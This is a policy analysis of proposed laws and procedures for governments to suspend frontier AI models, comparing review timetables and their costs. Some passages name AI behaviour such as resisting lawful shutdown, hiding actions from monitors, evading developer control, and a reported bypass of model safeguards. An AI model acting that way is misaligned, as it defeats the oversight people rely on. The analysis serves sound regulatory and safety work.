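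The secretary must first determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. One kind is unintended conduct by a model that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. Other kinds, which require no injury, include a model interfering with a lawful shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitoring system, or pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Conduct during structured testing does not count.

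The bill would let the secretary use this power only after a covered incident, although Lieu's office described it as applying to any AI system that "can cause catastrophic harm". If government testers found that a perfectly obedient model would design a dangerous virus for anyone who asked, the secretary could not use the power, because no covered incident would have occurred.

The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, and the secretary has five days to decide. The FAA's emergency procedure has the same deadlines, but an independent board decides whether the emergency is real. Under this bill, the secretary reviews his own order, and if he does nothing for five days, the company loses. The company can also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order, but the court has no deadline to rule. The bill does not require officials to warn the company first,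 show it their evidence, or set an end date for the order.

Customers would be better informed than they were in June, because the company would have to tell users, as far as practicable, about the order and how it may affect them. The secretary would also have to report to Congress on the incident and the action ordered, though again with no deadline. The bill does not require anyone to publish anything about an order.

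Some lawyers and technologists oppose any mandatory kill switch, arguing in the Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday* that it would create new dangers for infrastructure and that regulators should concentrate on testing, security and resilience. The bill partly addresses this concern by requiring the secretary to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when he writes the rules on shutdown capability. He may also have companies prepare to move essential work to a backup system or an older model. The only express limit on his emergency orders, however, is proportionality.

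### Provisional and final orders in the FRONTIER Act

The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has a much fuller emergency procedure. It lets the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", even if nothing has gone wrong yet. The risk must be of a single incident that would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. It must also come from the model helping someone develop a weapon, including a cyber weapon; committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading its developer's or user's control.

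The definition excludes information that people can already find in much the same form without an AI model. Anthropic defended Fable 5 by arguing that rival models give the same answers, but a developer could not use this exclusion by showing that. The comparison could still help in a case about weapons, because the model must have given assistance "that is not publicly available".

The secretary can act in two stages, starting with a provisional order that requires only a preliminary determination and no technical assessment. The secretary must normally give the developer notice and a chance to respond and fix the problem. If the danger is too imminent for that, the secretary must explain why in writing when serving the order. Every order must state the conditions for lifting it and, if a repair would remove the danger, describe that repair.

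A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a final order requires a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk and lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it only on a new finding about the facts at that time, and cannot repeat an expired provisional order unless the facts have materially changed. Many expiry rules lack this last restriction.

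The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the department must then decide within 30 days. The secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order and give the developer all the information the secretary relied on. The hearing provision has no exception for classified material, so it goes further than *Ralls*, in which the court ordered disclosure of unclassified evidence only. Intelligence agencies would probably resist such disclosure or keep their best evidence out of the file.

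The procedure is weakest in its first 45 days. The secretary can choose the hearing officer, and no court may review a provisional order until a final order follows, except on claims that the section itself, or the secretary's structure or authority under the Act, is unconstitutional. A developer that asked for a hearing on the first day might wait until day 31 for a decision, which is longer than the 18 days the June controls on Anthropic lasted. If a provisional order lapses without a final order, no judge ever rules on whether the secretary had enough evidence.

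The publication requirement has the same gap, because it doesn't cover a provisional order that expires on its own. The secretary must publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, and justify any redactions. Congress would still know about the provisional order, because the secretary must send the relevant committees a copy of every order within three days and report on the use of the power twice a year.

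### Approval before release and evaluators inside companies

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised FRONTIER Act with the two newest proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, whereas the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have done so in several areas. A separate Senate draft from September would override them, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

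The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Like the MONITOR Act, it relies on independent organisations to check developers' work.

Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Officials, who now have to act to stop a release, could then hold a model back just by not deciding. But unless the bill provides otherwise, developers would gain the APA's protections for licence applicants and holders. They could also challenge a refusal in court much more easily than a request made by telephone.

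The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone, including the company's own staff, uses them. The commerce secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The regulator could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a set level of human oversight. These powers would let the regulator stop research that no customer would see, which the NSA has so far done by request.

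The draft would give the secretary emergency powers almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. During that period, officials might be able to halt a model before they had written the standards its developer was supposed to meet. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) promises "due process" and confines the emergency power to serious and immediate dangers. The strength of these protections will depend on the deadlines and on who conducts the review.

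In the table, "no provision" means the bill has no rule on the point. "No reported answer" means only that Hashim and colleagues' comparison does not give an answer.

| Question | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, July version | Revised FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may issue a directive? | Homeland security secretary | Commerce secretary | Commerce Department in all three |
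| On what finding and evidence? | A covered incident has occurred; no standard of proof | Imminent catastrophic risk, first as a preliminary determination and then as a written finding | MONITOR: the model lacks approval. SAFE AI: serious and immediate danger for emergency orders. FRONTIER: a dangerous model, with no exact test reported |
| With what notice? | No provision | Notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close | SAFE AI: a promise of "due process". Others: no reported answer |
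| For how long? | No provision | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | No reported answer |
| Reviewed by whom and how fast? | The same secretary in five days; the D.C. Circuit with no deadline | A department hearing, with a decision 30 days after the request; a court only after a final order | No reported answer |
| Published when? | No provision | Final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, with no deadline | No reported answer |
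| Does it also cover requests? | No provision | Arguably, if they rest on imminent catastrophic risk | No reported answer |

Moran has also introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act. According to the article on Lieu's website, the bill would give developers seven days to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department. The department would have to tell Congress about the most serious ones within 48 hours.

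### The European Union's power to recall a model

Article 93 of the EU AI Act already lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls this a request, but it is in substance an order, because Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that ignores it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

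Article 93 of the EU AI Act sets a looser test for a recall, its strongest measure, than for risk reduction. The Commission can ask a provider to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", but a recall need only be "necessary and appropriate". EU law also requires official measures to be proportionate, so a court would probably still expect strong evidence for a recall.

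Article 94 of the EU AI Act gives providers the protections that makers of ordinary products already have under a 2019 regulation. Officials must state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the provider how to challenge it. They must also give the provider at least ten working days to be heard beforehand. If the matter is too urgent for that, they must hear the provider as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the measure. Neither the Kill Switch Act nor the July FRONTIER Act guarantees a minimum period for a reply.

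The Act also lets the Commission's AI Office open a "structured dialogue" with a provider before requesting a measure. If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding by a formal decision. Anthropic made similar promises when the June controls ended, but nobody outside the talks knows which of them, if any, are binding.

Otherwise, the European provider is no better off than an American one would be. Article 93 sets no end date for a restriction and does not require its publication. The provider can ask the EU's General Court to annul a decision and to suspend it in the meantime, but the court has no fixed deadline for ruling.

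The Act's timetable let the Commission use Article 93 only from 2 August 2026, after Fable 5 went offline in June. No restriction, withdrawal or recall under the article appears to have become public, so the ten-day rule and its urgency exception seem untested on AI models, though regulators have used them with other products.

### Proposals from outside Congress

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. Independent evaluators would report any such risk to the Commerce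 Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

The department would then have to ask a judge to block the release (Neely, 2026, *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*). This would offer some protection against favouritism, because an official who wanted to hold back one company's model and not its rival's would have to persuade someone outside the administration. The evaluators would be a weaker safeguard because developers could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

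Neely also sees a conflict of interest in letting a regulated company draft its own test, since the company may set a standard it knows it can meet. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft bill could make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic said it would revise the bill after criticism from safety advocates.

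Martijn Rasser, a technology policy specialist, wants officials to have options between doing nothing and taking a model offline. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, proposes an independent review agency with four levels of response:

1. For a narrow jailbreak, the developer repairs the fault and monitors the model.
2. For a moderate increase in what misusers can do, it limits access and keeps better logs.
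3. For a highly dangerous ability with safeguards that people can bypass, it accepts temporary restrictions until it has reduced the risk.
4. For an acute threat to national security, the agency issues an emergency order and begins a classified review.

The agency would normally review each model for 30 days before release. In an emergency, it would have 72 hours to check the claim. It could then impose a temporary order and would have to produce a written determination within 30 days. An order would lapse if the agency missed a deadline, and the government would always have the burden of proof.

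Rasser argues that 72 hours could be enough, even though developers spend months testing their own models, because the agency would only have to check one specific claim against test results it already held. He suggests building it around the Commerce Department's testing centre, which has carried out more than 40 evaluations. But the centre has only about 30 staff and has received about $30 million since 2024. Rasser cites an estimate that a properly equipped centre would need about $84 million a year. The plan is weakest during an attack, when officials may not have three days to confirm a claim before they act.

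The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need a temporary power to restrict models, but wants any use of it to come with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a vote in Congress to override the president. An override would be hard to use because, since *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress can reverse such a decision only by passing a new law, which the president can veto. Congress could avoid this problem by having each restriction end after a fixed period unless Congress passes a law to continue it. Officials could object that a dangerous model might then return because Congress was in recess or could not agree.

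### Whether a clear power would lead to more orders

Officials may use a power more often if a law grants it expressly. Lutnick had to fit an online service into rules written for exports, and his department could not be sure that a court would agree. Express authority would also make requests more effective, even if officials never used it. A developer that refused a request would know that an order might follow, and that disobeying it could cost up to $10 million a day under the July FRONTIER Act or $20 million a day under the Kill Switch Act.

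Legal doubt did little to restrain officials in 2026. They acted against Anthropic anyway, and they got OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 without publicly citing any authority. The July FRONTIER Act would make it harder for them to act. A secretary would have to predict a catastrophe in writing before issuing a final order, defend the evidence at a hearing if the developer asked for one, and send every order to committees that might be hostile. The Kill Switch Act would require much less of the secretary once an incident had occurred. Under the MONITOR Act, officials would make a decision about every advanced model, so the government would intervene more often by design.

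A strict test for orders could also lead officials with weak evidence to make more requests instead, as the FDIC's crypto pause letters suggest.

### Ways around a new statute

If the Kill Switch Act had been law in June, Lutnick could still have sent Anthropic the same letter. The bill leaves export controls and all other federal powers unchanged, and does not mention requests. Rasser objects to "closed-door pressure" but does not call for his proposed authority to be the only one. The EU AI Act leaves national security to the member states, so a European government could also act under its own security laws without following Article 94.

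The July FRONTIER Act comes closest to closing the gap. Section 8(l) would make the emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An action outside that procedure would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue to stop it. The clause covers any action with the "purpose or effect" of restricting a model, which is broad enough to include a telephone call. A president who ignored the clause would also be in a weak legal position. In *Youngstown* (1952), the Supreme Court blocked President Truman's seizure of steel mills, and Justice Jackson's influential concurrence explained that presidential power is weakest when it conflicts with the will of Congress.

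However, whether the clause applies depends on the reason for the action. Lutnick's letter cited the risk that the models would reach foreign military intelligence, so the department could argue that section 8(l) did not apply. Anthropic would reply that the real reason was the hacking danger Sacks had described, and that the clause applies if catastrophic risk is a "substantial part" of the ground for the action. But officials could answer that they had not expected 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. They would then have more freedom to use other powers when the danger was small than when it was great, and a safety law should do the reverse.

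Section 8(l) would also do little about requests in practice, because it would make them unenforceable and they already are. The developer could ask a court for an order against further pressure, but that would mean suing the department that decides on its next model. Hashim and colleagues do not mention in their comparison whether Trahan kept the clause in the revised bill.

The Center for American Progress would apply its safeguards "regardless of the authority used". This is better than exclusivity because officials could still use export controls to stop, for example, a shipment of model weights to a hostile army, but could not avoid disclosure and review by choosing a different statute. So far the proposal is one sentence in a policy article. To cover a case like GPT-5.6, Congress would have to define a restriction as any government communication meant to delay, limit or withdraw a model,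 so that officials had to register requests as well as orders.

Without such a rule, officials can keep setting requirements while Congress debates the bills. The week Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, Hashim and colleagues reported that a White House group called the SI Force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

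## Three procedures tested on two emergencies

Congress has not tried any of the proposed procedures in a real AI emergency, but worked examples can show where each one would do well or badly. The three compared here cover most of the range:

- Open-ended letter: officials send a confidential order that takes effect at once and lasts until they withdraw it, as in June.
- Act first: the order takes effect at once, but an independent reviewer rules on it within three days, and it lapses after 14 days unless a separate board ratifies it.
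- Approval first: officials must persuade an independent body before the order takes effect.

### Three timetables

The deadlines for the last two procedures are suggestions adapted from the aviation, transport and surveillance rules. The approving body would be a judge sitting with two security-cleared technical experts.

| Time | Open-ended letter | Act first | Approval first |
|---|---|---|---|
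| Before hour 0 | Officials decide among themselves | Officials write down the danger, their evidence and their legal authority | The same |
| Hour 0 | The order takes effect | The order takes effect, and the developer receives the reasons and unclassified evidence | The body receives the application, and the developer receives the reasons and unclassified evidence |
| Hour 1 | Customers find the model gone | The developer tells customers who ordered the withdrawal and when the review is due | Customers notice nothing |
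| Hour 6 | No duty to hear the developer | The developer may propose a narrower restriction | The developer answers in writing |
| Hour 12 | Talks, if officials want them | Officials accept or reject the narrower restriction | The body approves, narrows or refuses the order |
| Day 1 | No duty to customers | Hospitals and other urgent users may apply for monitored access | The same, if the body approved the order |
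| Day 3 | Talks may continue | The reviewer keeps, narrows or suspends the order | The developer may return with new evidence |
| Day 14 | Talks may continue | The order lapses unless the board ratifies it | The order lapses unless the body approves a new application |
| Day 30 | No duty to publish | Officials publish their reasons, without the technical details | The same |

In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Raffi Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, says a proper shutdown process needs a stated threshold, written reasons, a way to contest the decision and independent checks. The act-first and approval-first procedures provide all of these except the threshold, which would have to come from a published rule.

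### A disputed failure of safeguards

In the first case, a business partner tells an agency on a Friday afternoon that it has got past the safeguards of a model millions of people use. The partner's report shows the model finding and exploiting a software flaw. The developer replies that older models can do the same. Nobody has reported an attack.

Under the open-ended letter, the model goes offline for everyone and the two sides negotiate. Frequent talks don't guarantee a quick result. Anthropic's technical staff met officials virtually every day in the first days after the June letter, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald, but Fable 5 stayed offline for 18 days. Some people had expected it to take longer. On 18 June, a forecaster in FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) put the most likely midpoint for the model's return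 at 22 July, 40 days after the order.

Under act first, the reviewer has until Monday afternoon to find out whether testers can reproduce the bypass, whether other available models can do the same thing, and whether anyone except the researchers has used it. Anthropic has proposed a scoring scheme that would help with the first two questions. It rates a bypass by how much ability an attacker gains, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. To answer the third question, the reviewer could search the developer's records. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate bypasses.

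The reviewer could also narrow the order. When Fable 5's safeguards block a request, Anthropic passes it to an older model. A narrower order could require the developer to do the same with every question about computer security and leave the rest of the service running. Anthropic already chooses how many borderline requests to block, so it could probably have blocked many more within hours, although a precise fix took about two weeks.

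Requiring approval first keeps the model online until early Saturday. The body might notice that officials had not tested any other model and tell them to do so. That would spare millions of customers a needless withdrawal. But if the technique began to spread online on Friday evening, attackers would have several hours to use it.

### When acting first pays

Whether to act before a hearing depends on three quantities. Let *p* be the chance that the danger is real, *H* the harm that each day of withdrawal prevents if it is, and *C* the loss that each day of withdrawal causes users and the developer. Acting before a hearing is worthwhile when *p* × *H* is greater than *C*. The figures that follow are illustrative.

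With *p* = 0.2, *H* = $100 million and *C* = $10 million, each day of withdrawal prevents $20 million of expected harm at a cost of $10 million, so officials should act. But there is an 80% chance that the order is a mistake. If a mistaken order would have lasted 18 days and a review ends it on day 3, the review saves an expected 0.8 × $10 million × 15 = $120 million. If it would have lasted 40 days, the expected saving is $296 million. The same figures therefore support both acting immediately and reviewing the order soon afterwards.

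Reviewers also make mistakes. Suppose a reviewer upholds 10% of mistaken orders and restores 10% of dangerous models. Upholding mistaken orders cuts the saving from $120 million to $108 million. Restoring a dangerous model causes a net loss of $90 million a day, because users regain $10 million of value while others suffer $100 million of harm. Over 15 days, the expected loss is 0.2 × 0.1 × $90 million × 15 = $27 million, which leaves the review worth $81 million. The review would do more harm than good if the reviewer restored more than 40% of dangerous models.

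Irreversible harm makes the test stricter. Suppose that restoring a dangerous model also causes a permanent loss, such as the theft of records that nobody can make secret again. There is a 2% chance that the danger is real and the reviewer misses it, so a permanent loss of about $4 billion would cancel the $81 million gain. If the reviewer instead restores only uses that keep 80% of the model's value and carry 10% of its danger, the permanent loss would have to reach about $43 billion to cancel the gain from restoring them.

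The next table compares each of the three procedures with leaving the model online over 18 days. It leaves out permanent losses and the 14-day expiry, and assumes an order lasts all 18 days unless someone stops it.

| Procedure | Chance of error in each direction | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended letter | No independent check | $180 million |
| Act first, with review on day 3 | 10% | $261 million |
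| Approval first, with a decision in 12 hours | 10% | $270 million |
| Approval first, with a decision in 12 hours | 20% | $224 million |

Approval first does slightly better if the body can be as accurate in 12 hours as the reviewer is in three days. It does worse once the body's error rate passes about 12%, which seems likely in a technical dispute on a Friday night. It also does worse if there is even a small chance of disaster during the wait. If a real danger had a 1% chance of leading to a $10 billion attack in those 12 hours, waiting would cost an extra $20 million on average, more than twice the advantage of approval first.

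Approval first is the better procedure when the evidence is weak. With these values of *H* and *C*, a day of withdrawal costs more than the harm it prevents whenever *p* is below 10%, so the model should stay online while someone checks. At *p* = 0.05, approval first with a 10% error rate is worth about $54 million, act first is worth about $32 million, and the open-ended letter loses $90 million. Officials might use act first too readily because it still produces a gain at that level, where the reviewer corrects most mistakes. They should have to explain in writing why the danger cannot wait 12 hours.

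### What the June withdrawal cost

Officials described the danger in June as diversion to foreign military intelligence and as a bypass that could enable a cyberweapon. They gave no public estimate of the harm's likelihood or size, so nobody outside the government can assign real values to *p* and *H*.

*H* also counts only the harm that withdrawing this particular model prevents. If nine in ten attackers would switch to another model, *H* falls from $100 million to $10 million. Each day of withdrawal then prevents $2 million of expected harm and still costs $10 million. Krikorian argued that similar abilities were already spreading. He cited British government tests in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated multi-step attack in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, completed it in three of ten. Ten attempts are too few to establish that the models were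 equal, and Anthropic described the newer Mythos 5 as better at such work than any other model. His argument is therefore stronger for Fable 5, whose safeguards held back most of that ability, than for Mythos 5.

The evidence on *C* is mixed. Legion LegalTech, the software company that sued, called its harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" in the complaint quoted by Business Today (2026). It also argued that a company cannot regain the competitive position it loses during a suspension. A plaintiff has good reason to describe its losses in strong terms, but a small company that built its product on one model could plausibly suffer such harm.

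Anthropic seems to have suffered much less. FutureSearch left its central forecast of the company's annual revenue rate in May 2027 unchanged at $93 billion, because Anthropic's other models kept running. It lowered its estimate of the chance of a stock-market listing before late May 2027 from about 88% to 78%, and Anthropic priced its shares in November 2026. The forecasts are one forecaster's estimates and don't include customers' losses.

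Customers' losses could be large in total even if each customer lost little. If 200 million people each lost five cents a day, the total would be $10 million a day. No published study has measured the actual losses. Officials who had to defend an order on day 3 would need at least a rough estimate, and applications for access from users with urgent needs would help them make one.

### A weakness in widely used cryptography

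In the second case, a laboratory testing an unreleased model finds a weakness in a code that banks and governments rely on. It privately tells an agency, and officials want the laboratory to stop the research and keep quiet. No customer has lost anything, and announcing the directive would alert other researchers that there is a weakness to find.

The laboratory found the danger itself, so the disagreement is about how long to stay silent, and whether more research would help defenders more than attackers. Silence also loses value over time. Anthropic (2026), in its joint statement with OpenAI, wrote that researchers at the two companies had found their weaknesses separately, which suggests that others could too. If a hostile laboratory had a 1% chance each day of making the same discovery, the chance would reach about 45% after 60 days. Meanwhile, the people who depend on the code would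 not know to replace it.

The open-ended letter protects secrecy best, because few people see it. VandeHei reported that the private talks about encryption began in the summer and that the secret held for months. However, nobody outside the talks could make officials decide when to warn the public. The warning on 2 December was confusing. In its own notice, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", but in a joint statement with two other agencies, it found no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). A reviewer who had to approve the wording could have asked the agencies to reconcile the two statements.

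In this case, the act-first procedure would have to drop the notice to customers and hold a closed hearing. Automatic expiry is also dangerous if a board's failure to meet would free someone to publish the method. The 14-day limit should apply only to the pause in research. The duty to protect the method would continue, with a review every 90 days, until users had been given time to replace the code.

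Requiring approval first works better here than in the first case. The laboratory holds the finding on its own computers, reported it voluntarily and has no reason to publish it overnight, so a 12-hour wait would do little harm. If an employee were about to publish the method, officials could act first and seek approval afterwards.

The main risk of any review is that more people learn the secret. Suppose, again for illustration, that each extra person has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking the method, and that a leak would cause $10 billion of damage. Each reviewer then adds an expected cost of $10 million. Suppose also that a pause would last 60 days and cost $2 million a day in lost defensive research. If there is an even chance that the pause is needless, and a review would then end it on day 14, the review saves an expected $46 million. A panel of three would therefore have an expected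 net benefit of $16 million, while a panel of five would have an expected net loss of $4 million.

Reviewers rarely need the method. They could judge the length of a pause from a description of which systems are at risk and how long repairs would take. If withholding the method reduced the damage from a leak by nine-tenths, even a panel of five would cost only $5 million.

A public announcement risks moving markets even if it gives no details. The Rupture Brief reported that bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 around the companies' announcement on 5 December and had lost the gain by mid-afternoon. Traders were guessing, because the companies had not named the affected algorithms. A brief price movement of about 3% is a small drawback if the warning persuades organisations to replace weak codes sooner, but it is a reason to settle the date and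 wording of an announcement in advance.

### Whether procedure slows defence

Officials can object that any procedure takes time and experts away from the emergency. The act-first procedure does not delay the order, and limiting the first hearing to the evidence officials had when they acted would take less of their experts' time. Rasser adds that companies can predict and price the cost of a scheduled review, whereas the cost of a sudden shutdown has no clear upper limit.

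Withdrawing a model can also slow defence. Krikorian reported that the Firefox team fixed 271 bugs found by Mythos Preview in a single release, and Axios described allies' cyber capabilities as "stunted" by the loss of the two newer models. But Krikorian's other figures weaken his case. By late May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in open-source projects, and maintainers had patched only 97. With so many repairs waiting, those projects may have lost little from 18 days without a tool for finding more flaws. A team using the model to write repairs or fight an attack in progress would have lost more.

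Requiring approval first delays an order, and no hearing can make up the lost time. Prior approval should therefore be the normal procedure when the evidence is doubtful or a laboratory controls the research, but officials who can show an immediate danger should be able to act without waiting for it.

### A duty to log every request

A stricter procedure for orders gives officials a reason to make requests by phone instead. Congress could require officials to log every request, including spoken ones, that a developer delay, limit or withdraw a model, or stop a line of research.

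Within 24 hours, the official would record the date, the people involved, the request, the legal authority or the lack of one, and an end date. The developer would receive a copy and could correct it. An inspector general and the relevant congressional committees could read the log at any time. The public would get exact totals every six months, with enough delay that a new entry would not reveal a discovery made the week before. Entries about cryptography would stay on a classified system and omit the technical subject.

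The APA already requires something similar in formal proceedings, where an official who discusses the merits privately with an interested outsider must put a memo of the conversation on the public record. That rule doesn't cover AI requests because they involve no formal proceeding.

The accounts of 12 June conflict, and Krikorian complained that nothing public lets anyone tell which is true. A same-day record would have shown what officials asked for and how much they told the company.

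Some officials would still avoid the log by hinting, or by asking an investor to pass on the message. Congress could discourage this by having each developer's chief executive certify once a year that the log was complete, which would expose an official who had left a request out. It could also bar agencies from using a developer's refusal of an unlogged request as grounds for a later order. An agency could still act on the danger itself, so a clerical failure would not keep a dangerous model online.

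The duty to log requests could also discourage useful conversations. A government tester who finds a fault should be able to describe it to the developer's engineers without filling in a form, so the log should cover only requests about release, access or research. A complete log would let Congress see whether one company received requests that its rivals did not, and how often companies might be obeying out of fear, but it would not stop them from doing so.

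### Quiet settlements

Companies may not want any of these protections if they come with publicity. Anthropic warned in its stock-market prospectus that government action could cause "significant reputational harm" whatever the outcome, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). A developer that can repair a fault over a weekend may reasonably prefer a private agreement to a hearing. Fortune (2026) described the relationship after the June controls ended as "an uneasy truce" and suggested that Anthropic's planned listing gave it reasons, beyond its federal contracts, to appease the administration.

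But the June settlement covered much more than one repair. Cyber Security News (2026) reported that the letter lifting the controls cited Anthropic's agreement to report security risks and malicious use, and to work with the government on release protocols for current and future models. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if the company failed to meet its obligations or circumstances changed, so these promises can work like licence conditions.

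The act-first and approval-first procedures could both allow settlements without keeping them entirely private. The two sides could end a review at any time by filing their agreement with the reviewer, who would check that it dealt with the reported danger and had an end date. Officials would publish its general terms once the fault was repaired. A promise about future models would need separate approval because it would cover models nobody has examined.

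A developer might still accept a bad agreement to get its model back on Monday. But the deadlines, which were absent in Anthropic's case in June, would improve the developer's bargaining position because it would know that officials had to justify the order on day 3 and persuade the board by day 14.
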